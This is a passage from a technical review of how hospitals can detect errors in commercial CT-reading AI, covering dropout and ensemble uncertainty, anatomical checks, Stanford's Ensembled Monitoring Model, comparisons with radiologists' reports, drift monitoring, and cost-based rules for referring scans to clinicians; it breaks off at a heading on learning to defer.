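Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on, each run on the same scan gives a slightly different score, and a wider spread of scores indicates a less certain answer. *TrustNet*, which describes a stroke detector for CT, used 20 runs per scan and found little gain in accuracy beyond about 10.

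The average score alone can hide the spread. Suppose one scan scores 0.5 on every run, while another scores 0.05 on half the runs and 0.95 on the rest. Both average 0.5. A measure called mutual information separates them:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The disagreement is 0 for the first scan and about 0.71 for the second. The first scan may be ambiguous. On the second, the network's answer depends on which units are active, which suggests that it was trained on too few similar scans.

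A hospital could also rotate the images slightly or add noise, resubmit them and see whether the answer changes. Unlike dropout, this doesn't require access to the network. In Maganti's retinal study, using six rotated or mirrored copies also identified wrong pixels better than using 30 dropout runs (AUC 0.881 versus 0.722).

Neither method detects an error that the network makes every time. All the dropout runs come from one set of trained weights, and a calcified fold of the dura still looks like blood after a small rotation.

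### Several models on one scan

An ensemble runs several models once each instead of running one model repeatedly. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, using a program that outlines the liver at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Three readers judged its outlines on 500 scans and found 18 that needed major editing. The program already consists of five networks, so the researchers could compare the five outlines with little extra work. Their best measure was the share of points on one outline that lie within 2 mm of another outline, averaged over all pairs of networks.

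This measure flagged all 18 failures and about 68 of the 482 good outlines, so roughly one alert in five was right. A signal from the program's final probabilities caught 9 failures and raised about 120 false alerts. With so few failures, the true sensitivity of the outline comparison could be as low as about 81%. The team needed 400 other scans to set the threshold, including 52 failures that a radiologist had to find by hand. Updating the program could mean repeating this work.

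Disagreement is only informative if the models fail on different scans. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, express this as an effective number of models. For M models whose failures have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.4 between models, five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.2. Adding more models can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. On endoscopy, MRI and retinal images, groups of four different models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones. Models that shared a pretrained network were far more alike than those that didn't. Shared pretraining may explain why the ensemble of Le and colleagues helped so little with lung clots, since all three of its models started from the same version of Merlin.

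A hospital can form an ensemble by buying a second product, without access to either model's internals. In the Stockholm comparison, only one of the three products often mistook the falx for blood, so comparing its results with those of either other product would have cast doubt on most of those false alarms. Misses shared by the products are harder to assess because Järlevi and colleagues did not recheck the scans that every reader and product had classified as negative.

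### Detectors of unfamiliar scans

Another approach ignores the answer and asks whether the scan resembles those the model learned from. A common version describes each scan by a list of numbers x from inside the network and measures its distance from the average training scan μ:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ records how the numbers normally vary together, so a change in a number that is usually stable counts for more. This calculation requires the network and its training data. A hospital could build a cruder detector from the images alone, using noise, slice thickness and the range of Hounsfield units, but it would have to compare new scans with its own past scans, which may differ from the vendor's training scans.

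*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports that one such detector, based on average dropout uncertainty, perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar scans on prostate MRI. Finding errors is harder, because a model can read an unusual scan correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. In Wisconsin, the head CTs that Aidoc's software read correctly had similar image texture to those it read incorrectly, so a detector based on texture could have done little to tell them apart. The built-in check in Aidoc's aneurysm software also did not block the low-dose images on which the software missed every aneurysm.

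### Checks against anatomy

Some outputs can be recognized as wrong from their location. Brain aneurysms form on arteries, so a candidate that the AI marks in a vein or in the face cannot be one. *Automated anatomy-based post-processing reduces false positives* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic check based on this. The check used other programs' maps of the brain, arteries and veins on each scan to discard any candidate that lay outside the brain region or overlapped veins more than arteries.

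They tested it on two research models and 143 contrast CTs with 218 aneurysms. False positives fell from 126 to 37 for one model (70.6%) and from 182 to 88 for the other (51.6%), and neither model lost a correct detection. When they instead discarded every candidate that touched a vein, each model lost 10 real aneurysms, because arteries and veins often run side by side. They also left one vein channel at the base of the skull out of the vein map, since aneurysms often form in or next to it.

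The check cannot remove false positives in places where an aneurysm could plausibly occur. One model marked 37 normal branch points or small widenings of the internal carotid artery, and the check removed none of them. It also cannot find missed aneurysms, because it examines only what the model has marked. The two models still missed 79 and 39 aneurysms. Kim and colleagues designed the rules after studying the false positives on these same scans, so the reduction in false positives may be smaller on other scans.

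Anatomical checks let a radiologist see why a candidate was removed. They could work for other findings too. For example, checking candidates against a map of the ribs would have ruled out the finger joints that a model mistook for rib fractures in scans of dead bodies.

### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

The most thorough test of a monitor for a closed CT product comes from Stanford. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) to check an FDA-cleared bleed detector that gives only a yes or no and a list of suspicious slices. They trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 head CTs from a public dataset. It then works as follows:

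1. The commercial product and the five networks each analyze the same head CT.
2. Each network goes through the scan in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its bleed probabilities, and answers yes or no.
3. The monitor counts how many of the five answers match the product's answer.
4. The count sorts the product's output into increased, similar or decreased confidence.

For an alert, confidence is classed as increased if all five networks agree, similar if three or four do, and decreased if two or fewer do. The rule for negative outputs is stricter, with confidence increased if all five agree, decreased only if all five find a bleed, and similar otherwise.

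The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

At least one network disagreed on 454 of the 592 errors (77%). About a third of the disputed outputs were wrong, four times the share among undisputed ones. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, although most disputed outputs were right.

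Nearly all the errors were missed bleeds. The paper splits each group into positive and negative cases, and the counts match the 1,315 scans with a bleed only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's output. On that reading, the product missed 532 bleeds and raised 60 false alarms, so its sensitivity was only 59.5%. A better product would make fewer errors, but those might be harder to detect, so the monitor might do worse with it.

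Flagging every disputed output would mean reviewing 1,302 scans, 45% of the total. The stricter thresholds flag fewer scans but miss many more errors. The accuracy gains that Fang and colleagues report imply that the decreased-confidence group contained about a third of the false alarms and a fifth of the missed bleeds, or roughly 120 of the 592 errors. Most of the other disputed errors were negative outputs labeled "similar confidence".

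### Why prevalence decides whether the warnings help

Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, and assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a decreased-confidence output would always correct it. They then compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of needless reviews. For alerts, the gain was larger at every prevalence, from 4.7% against 0.89% at 30% prevalence to 38% against 0.14% at 5%. For negative outputs, the gain was clearly larger only at 30% prevalence (3.4% against 1.1%). The two were about equal at 15% (1.4% and 1.3%), and the gain was smaller at 5% (0.41% against 1.4%).

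These percentages are hard to compare because they seem to have different bases. The gains are relative to the accuracy of the alerts or of the negative outputs, while the needless reviews fit the other figures only as a share of all scans. Converted into approximate counts per 1,000 scans, they look like this:

| Prevalence | False alarms caught | Correct alerts reviewed | Missed bleeds caught | Correct negatives reviewed |
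|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The result follows from the columns for negative outputs, where all five networks contradicted the product on about 19% of missed bleeds and 1.6% of correct negatives, whatever the prevalence. As bleeds become rarer, the networks catch fewer misses and query more correct negatives by mistake. The two counts are equal at a prevalence of about 17%.

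The warnings can still be useful below that point. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would take a second look at about 18 negative outputs in every 1,000 scans and find four missed bleeds, which many departments might accept. The comparison treats a needless look and a missed bleed as equally bad, but few doctors would. For alerts at 30% prevalence, the counts are less favorable than the percentages suggest, because needless reviews slightly outnumber the false alarms caught.

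To build its own monitor, a hospital would need labeled scans for each disease. The benefit of adding training scans leveled off at around 10,000, and the benefit of adding networks leveled off at four or five. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, perhaps because large networks had adapted too closely to the 41% prevalence in the training data. The Stanford team also reports in its policy brief that performance differed by gender, age and race.

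### Errors that draw no disagreement

On 138 scans, the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. Fang and colleagues report that these were 4% of all scans, but they were 23% of the errors. They included 117 missed bleeds and 21 false alarms, mostly involving extremely subtle bleeds and structures that closely resemble blood.

A lesion that is hard for one model to detect is usually hard for the others, which is why several chat models miss the same lung nodule and why all five networks can miss the hardest bleeds. If a bleed is so faint that each network independently has a 90% chance of missing it, all five miss it 59% of the time. Shared training data could make the models miss even more of the same cases, and the Stanford team could not find out whether the commercial product had trained on the same public dataset as their monitor.

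Every method based on disagreement can miss an error when all the predictions are wrong in the same way. If a thin layer of blood is barely brighter than brain, most dropout runs will give it a low score, altered copies of the scan will not make it clearer, and other networks will receive the same faint signal. Networks can also all mistake a dense tumor for blood, because each has learned that a bright patch in that position usually means blood.

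The other methods don't catch all the remaining errors. The AI can confidently give a low score to a subtle bleed on a scan that looks ordinary, and an anatomical check then has no marked bleed to examine. Something that closely resembles a bleed often lies where a bleed could be, so an anatomical check may not flag it either.

Agreement still provides some information. Based on the Stanford counts, about 0.9% of unanimous negatives would be missed bleeds at 5% prevalence, compared with 2.2% of all the product's negatives. But a radiologist who sees the label "increased confidence" might look less carefully at these scans. Fang and colleagues suggest training future monitors on synthetic scans with faint bleeds and convincing mimics, but they have not yet tested this.

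## Finding errors by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports

After radiologists sign their reports, a hospital's quality team can compare them with the AI's results across thousands of scans and ask experts to settle the cases where they differ. This can reveal errors that a check on a single scan would miss, such as a false alarm that several AI models agree on. The comparison usually comes too late to affect the first reading, but a fast system can get a wrong report corrected within a day.

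### What agreement and disagreement reveal

For any one finding, each scan falls into one of four groups:

| AI result | Report | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both are wrong, or each means a different spot |
| Positive | Negative | False alarm by the AI, or a miss by the radiologist |
| Negative | Positive | Miss by the AI, or a false positive by the radiologist |
| Negative | Negative | Both missed the disease |

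A disagreement shows that either the AI or the report is wrong, and an expert has to look at the scan to decide which. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compares AI results with radiologists' reports for 3,316 patients with a suspected clot in the lung arteries. The AI and the report both found a clot in 633 patients, and neither found one in 2,588. They disagreed on the other 95. After expert review, the researchers concluded that the radiologists had missed a clot in 60 patients and the AI in 23. The radiologists had also reported nine clots that weren't there, and the AI two. Most of the clots that the radiologists missed were in very small arteries, but two were in large ones.

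The study counted 717 patients with a clot. This total is the 633 agreed positives plus the 95 disagreements, minus the 11 false positives, so the study treated every agreed result as correct. Any clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed is among the 2,588 agreed negatives. Leaving out any such clot makes both published sensitivities (96.8% for the AI and 91.6% for the radiologists) too high.

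AI and radiologists sometimes make the same error. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared all results from three hospitals with a reference standard. The AI alone missed 7 clots and the radiologists alone missed 17. Combining the two still left 2 missed clots and 5 false positives. Radiologists' reports also contain errors. *RADAR*, a benchmark for checking CT reports that is unrelated to Alibaba's model of the same name, cites discrepancies in about 3 to 5% of routine readings.

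To find shared errors, someone has to reread a sample of the scans on which the AI and the report agree. Few studies do this, because most of the many scans in that group contain no error.

### Shadow mode at Northwell

In shadow mode, the software analyzes live scans while the hospital hides the AI's results from clinicians. The Geneva study of brain bleeds worked this way. The radiologists' reports stay independent of the AI, and false alarms cannot affect treatment. However, correct alerts cannot help patients either, at least until someone reviews them.

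Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, used shadow mode to test Aidoc's aneurysm software on 3,856 CT angiograms (contrast scans of the arteries). Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the AI had a sensitivity of 84.6%, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists. The radiologists' positive findings were more often correct, with a PPV of 92.7%, compared with 78.2% for the AI.

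When the AI and the report differed, independent neuroradiologists decided which was right, according to Russo, in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*. The AI made 101 findings that were absent from the reports, of which 55 were real aneurysms and 46 were false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI had missed. Together with the percentages, these figures imply the following counts:

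| | AI positive | AI negative |
|---|---|---|
| Report positive | 110, all counted as real | 41 (30 real, 11 false) |
| Report negative | 101 (55 real, 46 false) | 3,604, all counted as healthy |

The radiologists had found 140 aneurysms, so the 55 more that the AI found would have raised detection by 39%. To achieve this, the radiologists would have had to accept all 55 correct alerts and reject all 46 wrong ones. Many of the additional aneurysms were also among the smallest, which doctors may choose only to monitor.

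The AI was much more useful for inpatients than for outpatients. It found 18 additional aneurysms among inpatients, with seven false alarms, but only four among outpatients, where false alarms outnumbered real findings. Russo quotes a Northwell physician who explained that inpatient and emergency scans are more complex, which leaves more for the software to find. A hospital with mostly outpatients could try the same product and reasonably decide not to use it.

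### Why the published sensitivities are probably too high

The Northwell sensitivities use 195 confirmed aneurysms as the denominator. The AI and the radiologists both found 110 of these, only the AI found 55, and only the radiologists found 30. The total would not include an aneurysm that both missed.

The overlap between the AI and the radiologists allows a rough estimate of how many are absent. Of the 140 aneurysms that the radiologists found, the AI missed 30, or 21%. Suppose it also missed 21% of those that the radiologists overlooked. The 55 it found would then be 79% of that group, which would have 70 aneurysms in all, 15 of them missed by both. As a formula:

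missed by both ≈ (AI only × radiologist only) / found by both = (55 × 30) / 110 = 15

This assumes that an aneurysm the radiologists miss is no harder for the AI than any other. In reality, a tiny aneurysm is probably hard for both, so the true number is likely to be higher. The effect on the sensitivities could be large:

| Aneurysms missed by both | AI sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
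| 0 (as published) | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| 15 (independent misses) | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| 40 (an invented higher figure) | 70.2% | 59.6% |

In every row of the table, the AI finds 18% more aneurysms than the radiologists, because aneurysms that both miss lower the two sensitivities in the same proportion. A hospital can therefore review disagreements to judge whether the AI adds anything, but not to learn how many aneurysms still go undetected.

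Rereading the scans that both the AI and the radiologist called negative would answer that second question, but it takes far more work than rereading the disagreements, which came to only 142 scans at Northwell. If 15 aneurysms were hidden among 3,604 scans, a random sample of 300 would contain about one, with a 27% chance of containing none. Even if experts reread 300 scans and found nothing, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 36 missed aneurysms among the 3,604 scans.

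Other comparisons also did little or no checking of scans that neither the AI nor the radiologists had flagged. AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports on 11,694 CT angiograms analyzed with RapidAI's aneurysm software. Reviewers checked the 1,206 scans that the software or the radiologists had flagged and confirmed aneurysms in 524. The software had found 460 of these (87.8%) and the radiologists 372 (71.0%). The overlap formula suggests that about 32 more scans with aneurysms could be among the 10,488 that neither flagged. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study of brain bleeds in which the researchers acknowledge that they mostly rechecked scans on which the AI and the radiologists disagreed.

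*Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a much larger comparison that improved on part of this method. Mosaic Clinical Technologies ran the test itself, using 237,905 past CT and X-ray exams. Radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI, the report or both had flagged a finding, which can reveal shared false positives. The reviewers didn't know whether a finding came from the AI or a colleague, so they could not favor either. But the subset left out cases that neither had flagged. The company says the AI's additional findings raised detection on CT by an average of 40.9% across 35 conditions. That average does not account for the false findings radiologists would have had to reject.

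### Catching a miss after the report is signed

Hospitals can also use disagreements to correct reports while it still matters to the patient. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a workflow for brain bleeds, neck fractures and lung clots in a health system that used Aidoc's software. A program read the reports and sent an email to the quality team when three conditions held:

1. The radiologist's report was negative.
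2. The AI gave a high probability of disease.
3. Nobody had opened the AI's result.

The third condition kept the number of emails low by excluding cases in which the radiologist had seen the alert and rejected it, which presumably included most false alarms.

Over two and a half years, the system processed 111,674 CT scans and flagged 46, or about one every three weeks. A second reading confirmed 26 missed diagnoses, so 20 of the 46 flags were false alarms. In 85% of the cases, the radiologists added a correction to the report within 24 hours of signing it.

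This workflow needs less work per error found than most quality checks, but the one missed diagnosis it found per 4,300 scans is probably a small part of the total. It did nothing when a radiologist opened a correct alert and wrongly dismissed it, and it could not detect disease that the AI had missed. An earlier study suggests how often radiologists miss bleeds without AI. According to HealthExec, Rao and colleagues at Yale ran bleed software on more than 5,500 head CTs from 2017 that radiologists had reported as negative. The software flagged 28 scans, and 16 of them showed a bleed, which is about one in 340 of the scans checked.

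The share of AI-only findings that turn out to be real varies widely. It was 57% in both of these studies, 54% for the Northwell aneurysms, and 97% in the study of 3,316 patients with suspected lung clots. But in Northwell's own study of lung clots, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), reviewers sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, so the AI was right in about one in seven.

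A likely reason is that the radiologists in the last study, whom a study leader calls "AI-informed", had access to the AI. If radiologists accept the correct alerts as they read, most of the remaining AI-only findings will be false alarms. A hospital that moves from shadow mode to live use should therefore expect fewer disagreements, and expect the AI to be right in fewer of them, even if the software works as before.

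### Software that reads the reports

Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports for tens of thousands of scans requires a program that can tell from a report whether the radiologist found the disease. Flanders, Peng and colleagues explain in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) that radiologists often resist requests to grade AI results as they work, and that checking reports by hand takes too much expert time.

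Older text-processing programs look for particular words and miss unusual phrasing. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, AI and reports disagreed on 17 of 1,534 heart CTs, and 12 of these scans showed a clot. But in two of the 12, the radiologist had reported the clot and the text program had missed it. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* found that only 9.2% of the disagreements about lung nodules on CT were real misses. The image software confused nodules with pneumonia, and the text program did not recognize some other words for a nodule, such as "lesion".

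Large language models handle varied wording better. AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes a study of 332,809 head CTs, of which Aidoc's software had flagged 13,569. In a sample of 200 flagged scans, the language model correctly classified 120 reports as positive and 79 as negative, and made one mistake. So about 60% of the alerts matched a bleed in the report. Such a sample can be used to estimate the software's PPV but not its sensitivity, because it contains no unflagged scans.

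Even a small error rate in reading reports can distort the results. In *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97% at extracting bleeds from head CT reports. Suppose a hospital uses it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, to check a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Assume that the radiologists' reports are all correct:

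- GPT-4o labels 96 of the 100 bleeds correctly, and the detector has flagged about 86 of these.
- It also labels 27 of the 900 healthy scans as bleeds, and the detector has flagged about one of these.
- The detector therefore seems to have found about 88 of 123 bleeds, a sensitivity of 71% instead of 90%.

The language model's specificity is the main problem, because healthy scans are so common. Of the 35 apparent misses, 26 would be mistakes by the language model, so a person who checks them can remove most of this error.

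Flanders and colleagues tested nine language models on reports of 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals that used Viz.ai's bleed detector. They checked 1,726 reports by hand, mostly ones that disagreed with the AI. In 236 of these (14%), the human reviewers could not tell whether the report described a bleed, often because it contained little more than "no change". On the rest, the best model found 85% of the reported bleeds and had a specificity of only 72%. These reports were unusually hard, so the model would do better on ordinary ones. Several models also counted swelling and bruises on the scalp, although the instructions were about bleeding inside the skull.

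The choice of language model also changed how good the bleed detector appeared to be. Flanders and colleagues measured the detector's agreement with the reports on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.522 when GPT-4o read the reports and 0.571 when all nine models voted. A hospital that changes its report-reading model could mistake a difference like this for a change in the detector.

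### Monitoring over time

An AI tool that performs well in its first months may perform worse two years later, because the mix of scans can change when a hospital replaces a scanner or starts to treat different patients. Flanders and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of AI models lost accuracy over time. Those models came from several industries, so the figure is a weak guide to CT products, but the causes apply to them too. Fang and colleagues write that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored once it is in use. Stogiannos and colleagues add that vendors do not always check their products after sale, although European and US rules call for it.

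A hospital can track several measures, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | What a change may mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans flagged | More or less disease, or a change in the software's accuracy | Cannot separate these causes |
| PPV | More false alarms, or fewer patients with the disease | Someone has to verify the alerts |
| Disagreements with reports, in each direction | More errors by the AI or by radiologists | Misses shared errors |
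| Scans without a result | A network fault or a new scan protocol | Easy to overlook, since no alert appears |
| New scanners, kernels and software versions | A possible cause of any change above | Depends on a complete log |

The share of scans flagged is the easiest measure to collect because nobody has to know which alerts are right, but it changes little when the software misses more disease. In a department that does 1,000 head CTs a month, 10% of which show a bleed, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would produce an expected 135 alerts a month. Chance alone would move that number between about 114 and 156. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the software would miss three times as many bleeds, but the expected number of alerts would fall only to 115, which is still within that range.

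After six months, the drop would be clear, but a fall in prevalence from 10% to about 7.6% would also produce 115 alerts a month. Staff can find the cause by looking at the reports. If radiologists still describe a bleed in 10% of scans, the software has probably become less sensitive.

Scans for which the AI returned no result should be counted separately. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans the detector failed to process, so we cannot tell from their data whether it failed more often at some hospitals. The log of changes can save a lot of time when looking for the cause of errors. The Siemens update tested in Würzburg doubled false alarms, and a hospital that did not know when such an update took place might look for the cause in its patients instead.

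### How many scans it takes

Small numbers limit every measure that depends on diseased scans. By the formula for testing software before installation, estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 scans with the disease (138.3, rounded up). The total depends on prevalence:

| Prevalence | Scans needed | Time at 1,000 scans a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,390 | 6 weeks |
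| 2% | 6,950 | 7 months |

Detecting a change takes more. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, using the usual 5% significance level. It needs about this many diseased scans from before the change and again from after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

At 10% prevalence, that is two months of scans before the change and two months after. At 2%, each period is almost ten months, during which the software would miss about 39 bleeds instead of 20. For smaller groups, such as patients with old bleeds, collecting enough scans at one hospital would take years.

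These numbers also depend on knowing which scans show the disease. If experts review only the disagreements, collecting more scans will narrow the margin of error, but the estimated sensitivity will still be too high.

### Registries and incident reports

Hospitals can reach the necessary numbers sooner by pooling their data. If 20 hospitals each see seven old bleeds a month, one month of pooled data is enough for a sensitivity estimate. The American College of Radiology runs a registry for this purpose, Assess-AI, which collects AI results and information from the radiology reports at participating sites. A pooled average can hide one hospital where the product works badly, so each site also needs its own figures. Because the registry relies on reports, it cannot reveal disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

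The FDA keeps a public database of incident reports on deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. An AI error enters it only if someone notices the error, connects it to the software and files a report. When a radiologist dismisses a false alarm or finds a bleed that the AI missed, the patient usually comes to no harm and nobody has much reason to report it. When both miss a bleed, the hospital may record it as the radiologist's error. The database also doesn't record how many scans each product has processed, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

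A patient's return to the hospital can reveal a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In the Yale study, one patient whose bleed the radiologist had missed came back six days later with a much larger one. A hospital could search its records for patients who return with a bleed soon after a negative head CT and have an expert reread the first scan. This would find some of the bleeds that both missed without rereading thousands of healthy scans, but only in patients who got worse and came back to the same hospital.

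## Deciding which scans a clinician should be asked to check

Comparing AI results with signed reports reveals an error only after someone has read the scan. In most hospitals today, a radiologist reads every scan regardless of the AI's result, but experts have little time for a second look. Lung screening programs are studying whether AI could clear normal scans without anyone reading them. In both cases, a hospital needs a rule for deciding which AI results a clinician should check.

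### The cost rule

Suppose the AI finds nothing on a scan. The hospital can accept that result or ask a clinician to check it. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the patient has the disease despite the negative result. For a group of similar scans, it equals 1 − NPV.
- d is the chance that the clinician finds the disease if it is there.
- M is the cost of a miss.
- R is the cost of the check.

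A check prevents a miss with probability p × d, so it is worth doing when

p × d × M > R

M and R can be in any shared unit because the threshold depends on their ratio. For example, if R = 5, M = 2,000 and d = 0.9, a miss counts 400 times as much as a check. The hospital should then check a negative scan whenever p exceeds 5 / (0.9 × 2,000), or 0.28% (about 1 in 360).

Few products come close to that. An NPV of 97% still leaves p at 3%. Each check then prevents an expected 54 units of harm and imposes a burden of 5, so a clinician should read every negative scan. At p = 3%, this conclusion would change only if M were below 185, less than a tenth of the assumed value.

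This is a realistic figure for lung clots. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots in a US hospital system that used an FDA-cleared AI detector. Radiologists reported a clot on about 3% of the scans the AI marked negative. Some of these reports may have been wrong. Among the patients who were scanned again within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot, though treatment could have dissolved it by then. Even if 54% of all these reports were false, p would be about 1.4%, five times the threshold.

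Whether a clinician should be asked to check a scan can depend on the setting. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for clot detectors. If 20% of patients have a clot, p after a negative result is 3.4%. On chest CTs ordered for other reasons, about 1 to 3% show a clot, and at 2%, p after a negative result is 0.28%, right at the threshold. A hospital therefore has to measure p separately in the two groups and take care not to mix them. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) excluded 7,594 routine scans because the patient had a dedicated clot scan at around the same time, so any clot might have been expected.

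A chest CT ordered for another reason still needs a reader, of course, because a clot detector does not look for whatever prompted the scan. The rule for a whole scan adds up every finding that a clinician might catch:

p₁ × d₁ × M₁ + p₂ × d₂ × M₂ + … > R

In the outpatient clinic described at the start, where 1% of head CTs showed a bleed, p was only 0.11% for the unflagged scans. That is too low to justify reading them just to look for bleeds. But if 1% of those scans showed a tumor, and missing a tumor were as harmful as missing a bleed, the tumors alone would be reason enough to read them.

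### The matching rule for alerts

When the AI flags a scan, the possible error is a false alarm. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and f the chance that the clinician recognizes it. A check is worth doing when

(1 − PPV) × f × F > R

With F = 200, f = 0.95 and R = 5, a clinician should check alerts whenever more than 2.6% of them are false. Even on a test set with many bleeds, 5.7% of CINA's alerts were false (a PPV of 94.3%). In the lung clot study, radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's alerts.

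The thresholds move in proportion to the costs:

| Assumptions | Check a negative scan if p exceeds | Check an alert if the false share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| R = 5, M = 2,000, F = 200 | 0.28% | 2.6% |
| A check costs four times as much | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Both errors cost a tenth as much | 2.8% | 26% |
| The clinician catches only half of the errors | 0.5% | 5% |

As the last row shows, a less reliable clinician raises the threshold, so the rule sends fewer scans for checking even though the checks catch fewer errors. The calculation is correct, because a check that often fails is less useful, but a hospital in that position would do better to improve the check.

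Checks can also introduce errors. If the clinician wrongly dismisses a share w of the correct alerts, the hospital has to subtract PPV × w × M from the benefit. With w = 2%, a check is worthwhile only when the PPV is below about 80%. Above that, the missed bleeds would outweigh the false alarms avoided. This doesn't justify acting on unchecked alerts, because triage software gives no diagnosis to act on. An F of 200 is also probably too low for a stroke patient who might lose the chance of a clot-dissolving drug. With F = 1,000, the limit rises to a PPV of about 95%. The values of d, f and w here are assumptions, and how often clinicians dismiss correct alerts and catch wrong ones has to be measured.

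### Chow's reject option

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier abstain, or decline to answer, to a 1957 paper by Chow. In the simplest version, every error carries the same penalty, and abstaining carries a fraction of that penalty. The classifier should abstain when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds that fraction. For example, if the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

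Misses and false alarms rarely cost the same in medicine, so Chow's rule becomes a pair of thresholds. Let p now be the chance of disease on a particular scan. Answering "no" has an expected cost of p × M, and answering "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Referring the scan costs R if the clinician is always right. Referral is the cheapest choice when

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

With the illustrative costs, the system should refer every scan with a chance of disease between 0.25% and 97.5%. These limits come from the two cost rules, assuming the clinician reads every scan correctly.

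The band narrows as R, the cost of a check, rises, and it disappears when R reaches M × F / (M + F), here about 182. Beyond that point the system should never refer a scan, and should answer "yes" whenever p exceeds F / (M + F), or 9.1%. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) add the reader's own mistakes to the cost of referral. They also derive a break-even price for a review, which is the total harm that referral avoids divided by the number of cases referred. They tested their method on tabular data, not images.

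Chow's rule works only with well-calibrated scores. If they understate the risk, a threshold of 0.25% will clear scans that need a check.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as it abstains on more scans. Coverage is the share of scans that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, researchers rank the scans by the system's confidence, let it answer only those above a cutoff, and vary the cutoff. With a good confidence measure, risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks.

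But the curve usually gives every error the same weight. In the invented example from the discussion of calibration, 700 of 1,000 head CTs scored below 0.2 (28 had a bleed) and 100 scored above 0.8 (70 had a bleed). If the AI answers "no" for the low group and "yes" for the high group, it covers 80% of scans with 58 errors, a risk of 7.3%. If it answers only for the low group, coverage is 70% and risk falls to 4%, but all 28 remaining errors are missed bleeds. By the cost rule, a clinician should read all 700 scans, because the reading would cost 3,500 units and prevent about 25 misses, worth about 50,000.

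A formula that combines risk and coverage can also mislead. Tushar and Rubin chose the cutoff for their lung CT slices by minimizing

risk + λ × (1 − coverage)

The hospital sets λ, the penalty for abstaining, which is 0.5 by default. Suppose a system is wrong on 40% of slices when it answers all of them, and on 25% of its answers when it keeps only the more trustworthy half. The formula gives 0.40 for answering everything and 0.50 for answering half (0.25 for errors plus 0.25 for abstentions), so it favors answering everything. Chow's rule favors answering half, because it counts errors per slice received rather than per slice answered. Errors then add only 0.125, for a total of 0.375. The less trustworthy half must have an error rate of 55%, so sending those slices to a reader at a penalty of 0.5 each is slightly better than answering them. A hospital that treats λ as the penalty for each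 review would therefore refer too few scans with this formula.

### Learning to defer

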